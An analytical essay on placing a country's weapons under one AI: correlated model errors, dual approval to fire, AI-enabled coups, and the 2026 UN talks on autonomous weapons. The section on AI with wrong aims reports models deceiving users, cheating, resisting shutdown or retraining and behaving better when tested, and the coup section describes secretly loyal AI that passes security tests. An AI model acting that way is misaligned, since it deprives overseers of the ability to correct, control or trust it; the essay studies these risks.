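Headquarters can be wrong about what is at a particular location. In April 1999, during the Kosovo war, the crew of an American F-15E was steering a missile by its onboard camera towards a supposed radar in Serbia, using coordinates from the air operations centre. Seconds before impact, the crew saw what looked like a church steeple and diverted the missile into an empty field. According to Scharre's account, the tape clearly showed a church but no identifiable radar.

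An AI on the missile might also have recognised the church. The safeguard was having somebody near the end of the attack who could see the target and had the authority to disregard the coordinates. A force under one AI could keep this safeguard by letting local systems refuse orders, but each refusal would disrupt the plan and reduce the benefit of central control.

Officers also differ in how they pursue the same aim, which makes them harder to predict. An enemy that learns how one copy of an AI responds to a feint can try the same feint against every other copy.

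### When backups cause accidents

Adding more systems, a natural response to the dangers of a single AI, may create new risks. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford who studies nuclear accidents, warns that redundancy, the use of extra components in case one fails, can itself cause accidents. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article on guards at nuclear facilities, he explains how security measures can increase the risks they are meant to reduce.

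An extra component can bring down the whole system. Downer gives the example of an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a 10% chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. A two-engine aircraft would be lost on about 2.8% of flights and a four-engine aircraft on about 3.9%, because the two extra engines nearly double the chance of an explosion while almost eliminating the chance that all the engines stop. An additional AI with authority to fire adds the same kind of risk. Backups can also give false signals. Downer cites Sagan's finding that signals from safety devices and backup systems in the American missile-warning network came close to triggering nuclear war.

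People may also be less careful when they expect others to catch mistakes. In August 2007, a US Air Force crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana under the wings of a B-52. The aircraft stood on runways for more than 24 hours without the usual nuclear guards. Sagan writes in The American Scholar's *On the Brink* that nobody had double-checked the missiles because everyone assumed someone else would. An officer who approves an AI's targets might likewise be less careful if told that a second AI has already checked them.

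Sagan's remaining concern is overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because extra protection makes them feel safe. For example, a commander with three backup systems might give an AI more weapons than its record justifies.

The size of these effects is uncertain. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a facility that keeps adding guards. The results supported Sagan's concerns about faults that defeat the whole system and guards who leave the work to others. Overcompensation alone did not make the system backfire, but it left less margin for other failures. These results depend on the model's assumptions, including that infiltration becomes easier when the guard force outgrows its supervisors.

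The nuclear security expert Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan had warned about adding guards but had not shown that it is a mistake. In one of Sagan's examples, each additional guard reduces every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn showed that if each addition reduces individual effectiveness by 5% of its current level, a growing force becomes almost fully effective and stays that way. No public data showed which assumption was closer to reality, so Bunn proposed running mock attacks to measure how well guard forces of different sizes perform. A military could do the same with backup AIs, provided the exercises test the people and machines together.

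### Dividing authority and using different models

The simplest remedy is to give each AI authority over a limited share of the force and cap the number of weapons it may have active at once. This limits the damage from one fault, but only if the same fault doesn't affect the other AIs too. Downer reports that several engines failed on a three-engine Lockheed airliner because the same maintenance staff had refitted the oil lines on all three without the necessary seals. Separate AIs could likewise fail together if they all installed the same faulty update.

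A force with a separate AI for each formation can install an update in one formation first and wait before giving it to the rest. Until then, the rest keep any fault the update was meant to fix. Dividing authority also creates boundaries where formations may interfere with each other or an enemy may find a gap. The software that coordinates the separate AIs could itself become a single point of failure.

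Using a different model in each formation would reduce shared faults, but probably by less than the number of suppliers suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one large set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and about 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. After allowing for accuracy and other features in the data, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies, so changing supplier may not make errors much more independent.

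Models from different companies also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about future events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would mean a perfect match. Overlapping training data is one likely reason.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that excess agreement between models depends on how researchers expect independent models to behave. Two unrelated models may both choose the same wrong answer if it is especially plausible. The cause matters for explaining shared errors, but a commander whose models all mistake the same bus for a troop carrier has the same problem either way.

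Choosing models for their differences helps a little. Tieman and Markou tested how well the answers of 38 models compressed together, which measures how much structure they share. They then formed groups of five models whose answers shared little structure and had each group vote. These groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. None of these experiments involved weapons, so they don't measure what fraction of a military's fault risk is shared, but they suggest that a military should not assume its models fail independently.

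Using different kinds of sensors may protect against shared failures better than using different suppliers. An aircraft can measure its altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite, and a fault in one method often leaves the others working. A weapon could similarly require both a camera and a radar to identify a target. A storm might still affect both, however. Downer cites experiments in which varied designs were safer than identical ones but less safe than fully independent ones would have been.

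Using several models also costs more, because a force has to test each one and train people on its weaknesses. Commanders may also resist using different models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that a shared decision rule can look best to each user and still leave the group worse off, because its failures are correlated. If every formation's commander picks the most accurate model available, they may all pick the same one. Their superiors would then have to order a few formations to use a slightly less accurate model for the good of the whole force.

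### Separate approval to fire

Where one wrongful attack would be a disaster, a military can require two parties to agree before a weapon fires. Suppose each party wrongly approves 1% of unlawful attacks and wrongly refuses 1% of lawful ones. If their errors are independent, both approve 0.01% of unlawful attacks, but at least one refuses about 2% of lawful ones. If a tenth of each party's risk of wrongful approval comes from causes that affect both, they approve about 0.11% of unlawful attacks, 11 times as many.

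American nuclear planners call this trade-off the "always/never" rule, which Hays describes. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. Each additional approval required makes unauthorised use less likely, but makes it more likely that a valid order won't be carried out. Requiring any two of three parties to agree reduces both error rates to about 0.03% if the parties are independent, but the mechanism that counts the votes must then be extremely reliable.

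A second AI is a doubtful choice for checking the first. When Kim and colleagues used one model to judge the answers of others, it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. A person with independent information is a better check, though they need time, which a planned attack usually allows. Another better check is a simple lock that blocks attacks on any target on a list of hospitals and friendly bases. The lock is fast and unlikely to share the AI's faults, but it cannot judge proportionality and depends on the list being accurate and complete.

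The best-known form of separate approval is the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, which prevents anyone from being alone with a weapon or a critical control. Bunn describes the rule as routine in handling nuclear weapons and notes that Russian nuclear guards use a three-person version. Its main purpose is to guard against insiders. Bunn and Sagan report in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

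The rule restrains the people who handle the weapons and carry out orders, but not the American president, who alone can order their use. Two people who rely on the same faulty display may make the same mistake, and two copies of one model barely count as two parties. A US defence law for 2025 stated that AI should not compromise "the principle requiring positive human actions in execution" of a president's nuclear decision. The provision is a statement of policy, but following it would rule out replacing both people with software.

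Two people could not carefully check every target in a campaign of thousands of strikes without a large staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends matching the level of approval to the risk and independently reviewing high-risk military uses. On that principle, one officer might approve an ordinary strike, while two officers from separate chains of command would have to agree before an AI could take control of more weapons, receive a new model or fire without human approval. Requiring a second officer would add a few minutes to these changes in peacetime, when they are rare. In a fast-moving war, officers might have to make them every day and would be under pressure to drop the requirement.

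## Who would hold power over a force commanded by one AI?

Requiring two officers to approve a dangerous change protects a government from one bad officer, but much less from a president or general who appoints both. The need for many people to carry out an order to use force has usually restrained such leaders. If one AI commanded most of a country's offensive weapons, whoever controlled that AI would need far fewer people to agree. Unlike the worries about faults and jamming, this objection to consolidation applies even to a system that never malfunctions.

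### When soldiers refuse

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, declared martial law. About 1,900 police officers blocked the National Assembly, and more than 200 soldiers entered around midnight, according to the Blog of the International Journal of Constitutional Law. The constitution lets the assembly demand an end to martial law, so Yoon had to stop its members from voting. He told commanders to "break down the doors and drag out the people inside". Soldiers arrived by helicopter and some broke windows, but they did not remove the members, who voted to lift martial law.

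The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. According to the unofficial translation in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), the court found that the quick vote was possible only because of public resistance and "the passive execution of duties by the military and police". That phrase suggests that the troops went where they were ordered but then did less than they could have. Engineers would normally treat such slowness in a machine as a defect. The court also credited the public, but it is hard to see how the members could have finished voting if the troops had carried out the order promptly.

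Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army, refused more openly and achieved less. On 18 May 1989 his superiors told him to send 15,000 troops and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles into Beijing, where protesters had occupied Tiananmen Square. According to the court-martial transcript in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), Xu told the judges he had argued that a mass political movement should be resolved mainly by political means, and that the task was unlike combat because good and bad people were mixed together. When his superiors insisted, he replied that they had appointed him and could dismiss him.

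But Xu also passed the order to his army's political commissar by secure telephone. He told the court that he had thought the unit should carry it out, although he was unwilling to take part himself. Others took his place in the chain of command, and the deployment went ahead. On 3 and 4 June, soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed people, or thousands by some estimates, according to The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square*.

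A simple model shows how much depends on the number of people and on how easily a ruler can replace them. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, and each has a 90% chance of obeying, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If the ruler can replace anyone who refuses with a deputy who is equally likely to obey, a post stays unfilled only when both people refuse. The chance of success rises to 0.99^20, or about 82%. If one AI directs the same weapons and has a 90% chance of obeying, the coup has a 90% chance. (These numbers are illustrative. Real commanders watch each other, so refusal can spread through an army, and so can obedience.)

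### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. In the most direct of the three mechanisms it describes, military and political leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, so they no longer need to win over the people who would once have carried out the coup.

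The people who build AI could also make it secretly loyal to themselves. Military robots might pass every security test, enter service, and then obey the head of the company that trained them. The remaining mechanism can begin without any control over the army. A few senior people in an AI project or a government keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, plan, persuade and hack until they are strong enough to attempt a coup.

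Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons, has similar fears. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he imagines millions or billions of armed drones, each controlled locally by a powerful AI and coordinated across the world by an even more powerful one. Such a force might defeat any army, and it could suppress dissent at home by following every citizen. Autocrats currently depend on people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to how cruel those people are willing to be. Amodei mainly fears that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

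He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, but also about democracies, where laws normally stop the government from using its forces against the population. A government that needs only a few people to operate its weapons might get around those laws. To his credit, he also worries about AI companies, even though he runs one.

To prevent such coups, Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most advanced systems with several parties. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

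Using several suppliers probably protects better against secret loyalties than against shared errors, because a loyalty that one company's chief executive planted would not normally appear in a competitor's model. But it does little to restrain a head of government who lawfully commands every supplier's products.

Legal limits are more relevant to that danger. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposes banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, ideally by police as well as soldiers. He also wants autonomous weapons, and especially the systems that direct them, to answer to courts and legislatures as well as to senior commanders. Judges or a legal review panel might hold an "off switch". This assumes the switch works without the government's help. If the army's own technicians maintain it, a president planning a coup can order them to disconnect it. An enemy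 would also try hard to find and use it.

### If the AI has the wrong aims

In a coup, somebody controls the AI, but it is also possible that nobody would. Developers train a modern model on a huge amount of text and then reward the behaviour they want, rather than writing its aims line by line. The aims it learns may match their intentions in every test but differ from them in new circumstances. Researchers call a model "misaligned" if it pursues aims its makers did not intend.

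The harm from a fault in training depends on what the model controls. An office assistant with a slightly wrong goal might write misleading reports until someone notices and retrains it, which is possible because people can switch it off. An AI with a similar fault that directs most of a country's missiles and drones might be able to prevent people from switching it off, and they would then lose control of those weapons. It would also command the forces that would normally put down an armed rebellion.

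A wrong aim can also be harder to discover than an ordinary fault. Testers can find out that software mistakes ambulances for trucks if they show it enough ambulances. A misaligned AI that understood its situation might behave well until it had the weapons, because its makers would retrain it if it misbehaved earlier. According to the Modern War Institute, nuclear security ultimately means controlling people through chains of command, locks and treaties, while AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers. False data that an enemy used to confuse the AI might also weaken the safeguards its makers had trained into it.

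Published findings about current models support parts of this argument. In tests by AI companies and outside researchers, models have deceived users, cheated on tasks, and tried to stop people from shutting them down or retraining them. Some behave better when they recognise that they are being tested, which makes good test results harder to trust.

Faults in training can also spread from one kind of behaviour to others. Amodei describes an experiment in which a model was told not to cheat during training but was able to. After cheating, it began to misbehave in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. He suggests that models may try to act like a consistent character, so learning to cheat can change the whole character. In a military system, a small flaw in how a model learned to plan supply routes might therefore affect how it uses missiles.

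Most of these results come from situations that researchers designed to provoke bad behaviour. None shows a model spending months hiding a plan to seize weapons. Amodei thinks the simple story of an AI that seeks power rests on several hidden assumptions, so he worries less about that story and more about unpredictable behaviour. An AI that behaved unpredictably while directing a thousand missiles would be dangerous even if it did not seek power.

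An attempted coup could also give a misaligned AI a chance to take power itself. A reader pointed out in a comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* that someone who relies on AI to seize power has to trust it and cannot easily use people to control it.

### Would leaders hand over command?

Many leaders would be reluctant to put an AI in charge. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no politician would surrender the decision to use nuclear weapons, or follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. Leaders are usually confident, and voters would punish anyone who proposed giving up the decision. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share authority. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the head of the Communist Party, can order a nuclear launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related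 requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none that concerned nuclear decisions.

This is a good reply to the fear that a leader will let an AI decide whether to start a nuclear war, but it assumes that putting an AI in command means giving up control. A ruler who fears that his generals will plot against him might expect to gain control, because he may believe that a machine built to obey him can't do the same. According to AI Frontiers, China's leaders want to steer military operations from Beijing, with machines that follow the orders of the party's leader. That preference makes them less likely to let an AI make its own decisions, but it also makes an army that answers to one man more attractive to them.

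Leaders have sometimes planned to delegate even nuclear decisions. The Modern War Institute notes that Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a partly automated Soviet system that passes authority to launch down the chain of command if an attack cuts off the leadership. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its nuclear command system. Both plans fit the idea that leaders guard their power, because each takes effect only if the leader is under attack or out of contact. They also show that a leader who fears losing control in a war may accept automation in advance.

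The reply is weaker for conventional weapons. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, and no president could have considered each one. Presidents already leave most such decisions to officers. Replacing those officers with an AI would take little power from the president personally, though it would remove many people who could object.

### The people a force would still need

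An AI-directed force would still depend on people to supply, arm and repair its weapons. Support roles make up more than 90% of military jobs, according to AI Frontiers, and many of those workers could refuse to work. A ruler would probably need soldiers as well. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) recalls General Matthew Ridgway's warning in the 1950s against relying on aircraft and ships because they seem cheap and easy. It argues that events on the ground can get out of control in ways that only large numbers of foot soldiers can fix. A navy or national guard with its own weapons might also resist an army directed by one AI.

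Today's armed forces fit this description, so a few people with a drone fleet would find it hard to take over a large country. The reply holds only if enough people learn of the plan in time and their refusal takes effect quickly. Mechanics who stop work cannot recall drones that have already taken off. Yoon needed only to keep a few hundred politicians from voting for one night, which would take far fewer weapons than occupying a country.

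It also assumes that the jobs and the rivalries survive. Robots could take over much of the loading and repair, and putting the services' weapons under the same system would weaken the rivalry between services. Amodei's drones that follow every citizen would be a way to control the ground without infantry, though nobody has shown that this would work. A government that wants to rely on human staffs and rival services as a check would have to protect them deliberately, even when automation seemed likely to save money.

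### An AI that refuses unlawful orders

The deployment in Beijing showed that soldiers are not a very reliable check on a ruler. An AI might be more reliable, because it has no career or family for a ruler to threaten, it can know the constitution in detail, and every copy could refuse at the same moment. When Xu refused, his superiors found other officers to carry out the order, but if an AI directed the whole force and refused, the ruler might have nobody else to ask.

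Amodei thinks professionally trained people are more likely than an automated drone army to object to unlawful orders. But he also suggests training the systems that direct such weapons to seek out and respond to legitimate oversight, rather than blindly follow orders.

In the example with 20 commanders, an AI that obeyed an unlawful order only 1% of the time would reduce the coup's chance of success from 12% to 1%, assuming the ruler asks only once. If his staff can try 100 different wordings, each with an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A human officer asked 100 times to join a coup would probably have told someone. The AI would need a comparable ability, such as automatically reporting its first refusal to a court, and a rule that it stops accepting orders from whoever gave the unlawful one.

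The reply also depends on the ruler being unable to change the model. The AI's refusal comes from its training, so anyone who can retrain it may be able to remove that refusal from every copy at once. Requiring approval from outside the government for each new version would help, as long as the weapons accept only approved versions.

Recognising an unlawful order can be difficult too. Yoon claimed that the opposition's conduct had created a national crisis, and the Constitutional Court ruled 111 days after it received the case, whereas an AI would have had perhaps an hour. But some of the legal defects were clear that night, such as the fact that the prime minister and the relevant ministers had not countersigned the declaration. A simple rule against using force to stop a legislature from meeting would have covered the case without the AI having to judge whether there was a crisis. The ruler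 might still get round this rule by telling the AI that terrorists had occupied the building.

The ability to refuse also makes it more important that the AI has good aims. Amodei notes that a model might learn that it should obey humans and should not do certain bad things, then see humans doing those things, and he says it is unclear how the model would resolve the contradiction. Commanders would also worry about an AI that refused a lawful order during a battle. A partial solution is to let the AI use its own judgement to stop an attack and alert people, but never to start one. A misaligned AI could still leave a country undefended at a bad moment, but it could not use its right to refuse as a reason to fire.

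### Does restraint lose to rivals?

A state that keeps many people in its chain of command might lose a war to one that does not. If a foreign ruler then took over, the defeated soldiers' willingness to refuse unlawful orders would no longer protect anyone. Amodei supports arming democracies with AI for this reason, and accepts that autonomous weapons have legitimate uses in their defence. In his June essay, he compares a country with powerful AI fighting one three years behind to Second World War Marines fighting medieval swordsmen.

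He doubts that nuclear weapons would make up for such a gap. AI might find a country's missile submarines or disable the satellites that warn of an attack. A government might also hesitate to use nuclear weapons against a drone swarm, even one that could conquer the country. The Modern War Institute is less sure that the searching side would win, because AI could also improve decoys and concealment.

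The argument for matching rivals assumes that victory would come from giving one AI command, not just from having better AI. Shared planning software does not need authority to fire, so a country could try to match its rival's models, drones and factories while keeping command divided, though its forces would act somewhat more slowly.

AI Frontiers points out that modest leads were not decisive in earlier arms races, which casts doubt on a second assumption, that a modest lead in AI would be. Britain launched 29 large warships between 1908 and 1912 and Germany only 17, yet the German navy fought the British to a draw at Jutland in 1916. China deters the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads against America's 3,700. AI may be different, because a leading country can use its models to build better ones and extend its lead. But governments also misjudge who is ahead. In the 1950s, Americans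 feared that the Soviet Union led in bombers and then in missiles, when it led in neither.

Some restraint may make a force stronger. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wants the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, but warns that carelessly handing lethal decisions to autonomous systems could endanger soldiers and discourage adoption. Troops have good reason to avoid a weapon they expect to attack their own side.

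Military success would not determine who holds power at home. Amodei accepts that even if several countries' AI systems balanced each other, each government could still repress its own people. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* calls his case for arming the United States strange, since he concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI. Amodei answers that a much stronger China could also threaten other countries. That justifies weapons for use against a foreign army, but not letting a government use them against its own citizens. Banning domestic use would weaken a country very little in a war abroad.

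## What have states agreed, and where do they disagree?

If every major power accepted the same limits on autonomous weapons, none would have to fear that its own restraint was helping a rival. Governments have discussed such limits in Geneva since 2013, when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The parties created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2016, and it agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019. The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

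In 2023 the parties asked the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be. An instrument can be a binding treaty or a non-binding declaration. States that opposed a treaty could therefore help write the rules, but the group put off deciding whether the rules would be binding. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the group had met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. Delegations worked from his successive drafts of the elements, known as the rolling text.

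### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgement"

The GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It does not contain the phrase "meaningful human control", which campaigners introduced in 2013. "Context-appropriate" lets the amount of control vary with the circumstances and leaves open when a person must exercise it. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that, during consultations in 2025, in den Bosch asked whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages its target, or whether people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance before the weapon begins to select.

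At the group's last session, which opened on 31 August 2026, he proposed "control and human judgement". The new phrase clearly requires only the judgement to be human, whereas the old one required both to be. Israel supported the change. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said the old phrase could suggest that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. People might instead exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its settings or the decision to activate it. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only some of the controls that the law may require.

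The British argument is reasonable but incomplete. A programmed boundary that a drone cannot cross is a real form of control, even though nobody acts when the drone turns back. But somebody has to choose the boundary with the particular attack in mind. Otherwise, a force could claim to have control by citing a list of automatic controls and an officer who judged the weapon lawful months earlier. The draft allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", and Bangladesh warned that this should not let human involvement become "merely remote or procedural". Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the group to add the word "human" to both judgement and control. Greece accepted the new word order because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

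Delegations also considered requiring that people be able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this seemed to contradict the notion of autonomy and would be impossible in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds. That is a good objection for a ship's missile defence but a poor one for a drone that searches for two hours, and a text could treat the two differently. The ICRC's delegate took a middle position, saying that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon but does require people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack.

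The group adopted the new phrase. Hours earlier, Turkey stated for the record that references to "control and human judgment" create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control, according to the United Nations transcript. A side event that week had the words "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title, according to the session page of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

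### What survived the last night

The group adopted its report on 4 September. Three weeks later *The Washington Post*, citing documents and three people familiar with the talks, reported that American and Russian diplomats had rewritten much of it on the last day. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a summary for China's Xinhua news agency, lists three deletions that the *Post* attributed to the diplomats. The draft would have required weapons to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, users to consider ethics, and people to review, before any strike, the military targets an AI identified.

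This happened in a closed meeting, after the UN had switched off its cameras and civil society observers had left. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice the number of diplomats in other delegations, and made changes faster than small delegations could follow. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, reports that the rewriting took place in the final 15 hours. Austria's public account is consistent with this. Without naming any countries, Austria told the September meeting that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes to the table at the last minute.

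The table compares the December draft with the adopted report, as delegates and journalists have described it.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Apparently still prohibited |
| Predictable and reliable operation | No separate requirement | Added during 2026, then deleted |
| Human assessment | A person assesses the legal obligations | Review of AI-identified targets deleted |
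| Ethics | "Due regard" for ethical considerations | Deleted |
| Area and duration | Limited | Probably still limited in some form |
| Number of engagements | Limited | Dropped before the last session, with no sign that it returned |
| Types of target | Military objects only | Weakened before the last session |
| Changes the weapon makes to its own mission | No significant change without a human | Dropped |
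| Legal review of modified weapons | Recommended | Dropped |
| Making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law | States refrain, with narrow exceptions | Dropped |

The text included the words on predictability only briefly. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, recorded complaints in January that the December draft lacked them. They had been added by the last session, and another United Nations transcript shows Mexico welcoming "predictability, explainability and traceability" as foundations for meaningful human control. There was a legal case for removing such terms. On 3 September, in den Bosch said that some delegations objected to terminology in one paragraph, probably these words, because humanitarian law has no agreed meaning for it.

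The surviving ban on unforeseeable effects partly makes up for the dropped requirement of predictable and reliable operation, because nobody can anticipate the effects of a weapon that behaves unpredictably. But the ban applies to use, while the requirement would also have given designers and testers a standard to meet before the weapon reached a commander. France noted afterwards that the report also lacks technical criteria for testing and evaluation.

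Tan adds that several of the deleted safeguards resemble provisions in the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons. A government can consistently accept a rule as its own policy, which it can change, while refusing to accept the same rule internationally. But the Pentagon is now rewriting that directive, so the United States could end up without these safeguards in either its own policy or an international agreement.

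The missing elements France listed included limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission. The December draft had ruled out any "significant" change without human intervention, including change through machine learning during the operation. Human Rights Watch wanted an assurance that only a human could change a weapon's targets and mission. Without such a rule, a commander might approve a search for rocket launchers in one valley, and the weapon might extend it to the next valley, where there is a village. The limits seem to have been deleted very late, because Turkey's statement on the last day still contained a reservation about a paragraph on mission parameters.

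The review of modified weapons was dropped for a different stated reason. The United States said the group had not had enough time to agree on when and how states should review changes. A modern weapon may receive software updates every week, and a full legal review of each would be impractical, so this reason is plausible. But the December draft had already addressed the problem by covering only significant changes.

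The limit on the number of engagements had already been removed from the text when the ICRC, Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and others asked the chair to restore it during the last session. Some delegations apparently considered it redundant because the text also mentioned the "scale" of an operation, but the ICRC replied that the number gave useful, concrete guidance on what scale means. The ICRC also wanted to limit the weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature, as an earlier version of the text had done.

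In den Bosch removed the paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained on 3 September that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, and that "should" might weaken states' existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the decision but accepted it.

The report also has a narrower legal basis than some states wanted. The draft at the session's start required compliance with "applicable international law, in particular IHL", which could include human rights law. Israel objected that this brought in obligations from other areas of law, and the United States proposed a phrase limited to armed conflict. According to in den Bosch, the adopted version refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict". Panama had argued that human rights law also applies in armed conflict, so states can still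 disagree about what the phrase covers.

In den Bosch called the report "a monumental result". Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations. The report commits the United States, Russia and China to the idea that people must exercise judgement over these weapons. But critics have little basis for holding them to it, because most of the measures that would have shown whether a state was doing so were dropped.

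### Is existing law enough?

The United States and Russia oppose new binding rules because they think existing law suffices, according to a March 2026 Reuters report on ThePrint. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It agreed that human control helps ensure compliance with humanitarian law but said each state should decide its forms and methods. Russia also expects autonomous weapons to reduce the harm of war, much as Arkin does.

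The United States was more positive about the talks. It praised the group for explaining how control and human judgement relate to each other, and asked for a mandate lasting several years, with subgroups on legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about national practice. It also said that the group still had to explain in more detail how existing rules apply to these weapons. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that existing law is enough. If the experts of 128 states need several more years to work out what the law requires, a commander cannot be expected to know it now. An American diplomat could answer that guidance would fill the gap as well as a treaty would, but this would hold only for states that intend to follow the guidance.

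Turkey was the most explicit opponent of a binding instrument. It joined the consensus on the understanding that the report created no new obligations, and said the group's work should not be "a step towards" such an instrument. It also wanted to protect its arms industry from any duty to share source code or training data. India did not rule out a future framework but wanted it not to restrict research or stigmatise new technology. It proposed that states use the group to compare how they apply the agreed elements at home.

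China's short, noncommittal statement supported the "continuous development of rules" and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. China has said since 2018 that it favours banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, but it has defined them so narrowly that the ban would cover few real weapons. Its definition includes only weapons that nobody can stop once they have started and that can learn to exceed human expectations.

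The United Kingdom welcomed the report and wanted a way forward with "broad support". According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *The Guardian*, the UK did not endorse the main call for a treaty, which Ireland led. France was willing to negotiate but would also accept a weaker mandate if consensus required it. Switzerland wanted a legally binding instrument and was open to combining it with political commitments.

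Austria, speaking for the states that wanted a treaty soon, argued that without common rules a "myriad of national approaches" would undermine the law, and that another mandate for discussion would resolve none of the remaining disputes. Panama suggested that the group meet for no more than five days if it was only going to repeat the last ten years.

Austria's argument that states interpret the law differently is stronger than the claim that the law doesn't cover autonomous weapons. All these states accept distinction, proportionality and precautions, but they disagree about when an attack begins, whether a judgement made at launch can cover a strike hours later, and how far a weapon may change its own instructions. Leaving each state to decide for itself would make those disagreements permanent. A treaty would settle them only if its text were more specific than the September report, and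 the states with the most advanced weapons resisted more specific wording.

### How many states want a treaty?

Supporters cite several numbers of states, partly because they count different levels of support. The smallest group proposed terms, and the largest includes states that have only said they are open to negotiating.

| Number of states | What they supported |
|---|---|
| 7 | A formal proposal for a treaty, from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama |
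| 50 | A strict negotiating mandate, in a statement of 22 October 2026 |
| More than 70, of which 66 are CCW parties | Negotiations based on the rolling text |
| 98 | A binding instrument, or openness to negotiating one |

The 50 included France, Germany and Italy. Bot Mutiny reports that the Ireland-led group wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. (The CCW adds rules on a type of weapon through a protocol, which binds only the states that accept it.) The count of more than 70 comes from Stop Killer Robots (2026). It had grown since September 2025, when a joint statement called the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations" (quoted in Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*).

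The Stop Killer Robots campaign headlined its count *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but JURIST describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to negotiating" one. A state that is open to negotiating may still want weak rules. If all 98 were parties to the CCW, they would make up 77% of its members, but the other 23% would include most of the states whose weapons a treaty would need to affect.

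### The November review conference

The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to start by the end of the year. Russia delayed the opening on Monday in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

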